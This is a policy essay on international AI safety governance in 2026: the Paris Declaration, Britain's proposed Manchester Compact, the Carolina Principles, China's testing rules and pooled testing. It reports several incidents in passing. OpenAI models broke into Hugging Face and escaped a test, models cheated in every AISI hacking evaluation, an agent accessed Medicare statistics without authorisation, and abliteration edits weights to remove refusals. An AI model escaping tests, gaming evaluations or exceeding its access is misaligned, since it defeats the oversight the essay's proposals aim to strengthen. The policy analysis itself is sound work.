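President Emmanuel Macron of France organised the meeting that produced the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

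Some of their promises are much easier to check than others:

| Promise | Who made it | What an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A common framework for evaluation and risk management | Governments and developers | Very little until someone writes it; there is no deadline |
| Evaluation results in a standard format, with a public repository | All signatories | Whether the repository exists and who contributes |
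| Support for independent evaluators | Developers | Little, because the wording has too many exceptions |
| Mechanisms to shut models down | Developers | Whether they work, if the company agrees to demonstrate them |
| Incident alerts | Governments and developers | Little, because there is no definition or deadline |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | Whether each of the nine governments has one |

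The repository could be the most useful of these. If a developer and a government institute both tested a model's hacking ability and reported the number of tasks, the attempts allowed and the margin of error in the same format, an official in Sierra Leone could compare the results without running a test. But the signatories promised to publish only "non-sensitive" findings, and each decides what is sensitive, so a company could publish its reassuring results and withhold the rest. The format should therefore require an entry for every evaluation, even if it records only that the company withheld the result.

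Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company that gave outside testers four days for its last model could do the same for the next one and claim to have kept this promise.

The promise on shutdown mechanisms covers training and internal use as well as public release. That is valuable because one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. But the signatories did not agree on who could order a shutdown, how quickly it should happen or what should trigger it. The declaration is weaker here than the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to stop if the risks crossed a threshold.

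The shutdown promise also covers only operations within the developer's control. This excludes model copies that others have downloaded, and several signatories publish model weights. The developers acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique that edits a model's weights to stop it from refusing requests, but promised no specific measures to prevent it.

The declaration is vaguest on incident alerts. Its signatories call rapid alerts essential but agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Companies that follow the EU's Code already have to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, so the declaration adds little for them.

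The whistleblower promise is clear enough to check country by country. But a confidential channel protects employees only as far as the law does. An engineer in San Francisco who was fired for reporting a danger to the Norwegian government would probably still depend on American law.

### Countries without a competent authority

The declaration's strongest commitment is to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under their oversight. The commitment has little effect in a country where no authority has set a standard.

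France, Finland and the Netherlands are in the EU, where the AI Office supervises frontier models. Companies there must already comply with the AI Act, so the declaration changes little. Britain has skilled testers at AISI but no frontier AI standard that companies must follow. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate and advise companies, but not fine them. Canada's main AI bill lapsed in January 2025. Bahrain and Sierra Leone have no public record of testing frontier models.

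The declaration also does not specify which country's authority applies when a company based in one country sells in another. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, did not sign the declaration and does not require them to meet a safety standard. The companies could argue that no competent authority has set one for them, at least outside the EU.

The word "recognized" would let small states rely on standards written elsewhere. Sierra Leone, for example, could pass a short law recognising the EU's Code, and a company already following the Code would have no extra tests to run. But Sierra Leone would still need to know whether the company was complying, and companies send the evidence to the AI Office in confidence. Sierra Leone could accept the AI Office's judgement, much as aviation authorities accept one another's certificates. An organisation that certified national regulators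 could advise it on whose judgement to trust.

The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. This flexibility makes the declaration easier to sign, but two signatories could keep their promises and still treat the same model differently.

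### Who did not sign

The main non-signatories are the United States, China, Google and Meta, as BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, pointed out. Amazon, xAI and Nvidia are not on the list either. The declaration is open to new signatories, so this could change. It includes Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the three companies with the strongest public models, but not the United States or China, the two governments that could most easily stop a frontier developer.

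A larger group of states had asked for more in September. Australia joined a call by 22 countries for compulsory testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, according to *Австралия присоединилась к призыву 22 стран ввести международные меры безопасности для ИИ* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. The countries asked the United Nations to consider a new international body that would develop standards, have them checked, and bring governments together when AI reached capability thresholds agreed in advance.

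Agreed thresholds are a good idea because governments could decide calmly, in advance, what would justify an emergency meeting. But the call contains no thresholds, test methods or penalties. The states would have to agree on a test before they could agree that a model had passed a threshold.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

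1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

Governments could write standards for the second and third guardrails fairly soon. They could copy incident-reporting deadlines from the EU's Code and the American state laws, and set minimum testing times and rights of access for independent experts.

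The first guardrail is much harder. Burnham cited a letter in which AISI warned that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A standard could require a company to monitor its models and keep a way to shut them down, but nobody can yet write a test that proves people will stay in control. The fourth guardrail is mostly a political aim, though keeping models away from bad actors could mean requiring a set level of security for their weights.

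The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long to act. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's finding that, by February 2026, the length of hacking tasks AI can complete by itself was doubling in under five months. At one doubling every five months, these tasks would become about five times as long in the year before the summit (2 to the power of 12/5 is about 5.3). Tests fixed in early 2027 could be out of date before the leaders signed the compact, so they should leave the tests to a technical body.

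UK AISI has begun some of the technical work. On 12 October 2026 it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which companies are not required to follow. The paper sets out the practices AISI thinks frontier developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry to develop them.

AISI's other work in 2026 suggests what a more detailed standard might cover. It found that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, so a standard should require testers to look for cheating. It also found that AI agents could do more with more computing power. A standard could require testers to report results at several fixed levels of computing power, which would make it harder to get a low score by stopping a test early. In October AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but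 that further training could undo it. A standard that required this filtering should also require developers to test whether the safeguard survives further training.

AISI has also promised to publish details of proposed new international standards, for discussion, before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. There was no sign of them by early December.

### The Carolina Principles

The G20 normally acts by consensus, so Burnham will need agreement from the United States, which wants other countries to regulate AI lightly. In September 2026 the United States hosted the G20's technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where they adopted the Carolina Principles. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) describes the principles as a call to invest in research, strengthen the path to market and enable trusted technology.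 Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that all the members endorsed them, including China and Russia. The principles are not binding, and the G20's leaders are due to consider them in Miami.

The text the G20 adopted, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), does not mention AI by name or urge countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it, although Eastland reports that it does urge this. The United States did want such advice. According to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026), a White House official said beforehand that the US would press other members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI.

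The ministers agreed to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and to limit new regulation to problems that existing law cannot adequately address. They prefer standards that set a required outcome and let companies choose how to reach it. They also want governments to consider what people lose when a useful technology arrives late. In a separate statement, the G20 ministers affirmed that consumers will decide which AI models best meet their needs.

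There is a good case for this approach. A medicines regulator knows how to judge a diagnostic tool, and a banking regulator knows how lending decisions can go wrong. A new AI regulator would have to learn both subjects, and companies might have to satisfy two authorities that disagreed. Early rules can also lock in a bad method, and patients can die if delay keeps a better cancer test from them. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, argued that policymakers should not treat every new technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem".

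Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which would lose sales if regulation slowed the industry, urged governments to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm and to make companies responsible for the safety of their products. This approach works well for small, reversible harms, because a government can learn from the first few cases, but it works badly for a stolen model or an engineered pathogen, where the first case could be a disaster.

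Existing regulators also tend to supervise products and services in use. A frontier model can be dangerous during training, before it belongs to any sector. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no medicines or banking regulator was responsible for the test they had escaped from. Most countries have a gap here, and the Carolina Principles allow new rules for gaps. Burnham could therefore present the compact as consistent with the principles, provided it stays narrow. The United States might still refuse, but it would have to object to the rules themselves instead of citing the principles.

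### China's rules and proposals

China, unlike most of the Paris signatories, already has a national regulator that can block a model's public release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed this process.

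China also has a detailed testing standard, with pass marks that have no comparable equivalent in the EU's Code. The 2024 version, which became the basis for a national standard in 2025, listed 31 risks and required companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Companies had to test the model on at least 1,000 of these, drawn at random, and at least 90 per cent of its answers had to be acceptable. A second test used questions that the model should refuse, and it had to refuse at least 95 per cent of them.

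These numbers make it easy to check whether a company has complied, but they measure mainly what a chatbot tells the public. The listed risks include political content banned by the Chinese government, discrimination and violations of privacy. A model could pass and still be very good at hacking. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they do not cover dangerous internal use. Separate Chinese guidance from 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is voluntary.

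In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, open to all countries and probably based in Shanghai. It would coordinate rules and help poorer countries use AI. It could attract governments that have no part in writing American or European standards. Western governments may worry that China would have too much influence over an organisation based there, much as China might worry about Hassabis's US-led standards body.

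China has reasons to be suspicious of standards written by its competitors. Eastland reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to control AI, and criticised Anthropic for keeping its most powerful models from China. Some limits do serve both safety and control, so each side will find it hard to prove its motives.

However, at a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, as Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports. Trump told reporters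 that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" and would not open up its technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The incident channel could produce a small but useful standard. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, the victim's government might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. To prevent this, the two sides would need to agree which incidents to report, how quickly and to whom. Neither would have to reveal how its models work. They could later try checking each other's chip counts.

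Any standard without China would leave a large gap. AISI tested the hacking ability of two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag persists, a safeguard that applies only to American models will delay public access to dangerous hacking abilities by about half a year. That is enough time to fix many weaknesses in important software, but criminals would still get those abilities soon afterward.

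### What states without a frontier developer can demand

Most countries host no frontier developer, and their citizens use foreign models. Britain is in nearly the same position, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but its parent company is American. Common standards would let these countries rely on tests that someone else ran, provided they could see how the tests were done. They would also learn about incidents sooner, and could refuse a model that failed those tests without inventing their own.

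Australia shows how a country can start by using its power over its own market. Ministers want AI companies to report incidents involving rogue agents to both the affected organisation and the national cyber intelligence agency, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). In September, they hoped to introduce a bill between late 2026 and early 2027. OpenAI had apologised for unauthorised access to Medicare statistics and for reporting the breach late. It offered technical support and a taskforce on incident reporting, but other companies might be less willing to help.

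How much a country can demand of a developer depends on how much the developer earns there. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue and earns 1 per cent of it, or $500 million, in one country. It would almost certainly pay $5 million for a test the country required. If the country also wanted two months to review the results, the developer might release the model on time everywhere else and launch in that country two months late, losing about $80 million in sales. The country's businesses would wait while foreign competitors used the model.

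Small countries like these could demand more from a developer if ten of them required the same test. The developer would pay for the test once and gain access to a market worth $5 billion a year. With ten different tests, it would pay ten times as much and could reasonably object to the paperwork.

This power has limits. A country can stop a company from selling a model, but it can't easily stop people from downloading one. Like the European Commission, it may fear American retaliation and hesitate to ban a model that its hospitals and banks already depend on. Small states should therefore set their conditions early and ask first for things developers can easily provide, such as incident reports and full test results.

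### Pooling testers

Few small states can hire enough specialists to test frontier models alone, and each might have only a few new models to test in a year. They have begun to cooperate:

- Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 to share information on models' abilities, work on testing methods together and open the way to staff exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.
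- Britain and Canada agreed in October to work on security standards that each could recognise, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* reports that they will also share sensitive information through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.
- UK AISI has published an "Engineering Playbook", with links to open-source code, that other organisations can use to build a similar institute. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

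These arrangements provide for sharing knowledge, but the agreements with Australia and Canada do not create a joint testing team. Medicines regulators have gone further through the Access Consortium, in which the regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom can divide up the assessment of a new medicine and read one another's work. Each then decides for itself whether to approve the medicine.

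AI institutes could copy this. One could test a model for hacking ability, another for help with biological weapons and a third for attempts to evade control. Each government would then apply its own threshold to the results. If ten states each contributed ten people, they would have 100 testers, the number the EU Code's drafters wanted for the AI Office's safety unit. Developers would probably also prefer one joint team to ten national ones, because fewer people would handle the unreleased model.

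A joint team would make some problems worse. Members might disagree about who could see dangerous results, especially if some belonged to an intelligence alliance and others did not. The poorest members might come to depend on the team and never learn to question its work. Each would need at least a few people who could read a test report critically and explain it to a minister.

The team would also need a legal right to test, which AISI lacks. Each member could pass the same short law, making a test by the joint team a condition of selling a frontier model in its market. The US government could still ask a company to refuse the test, but the company would lose access to ten markets instead of one.
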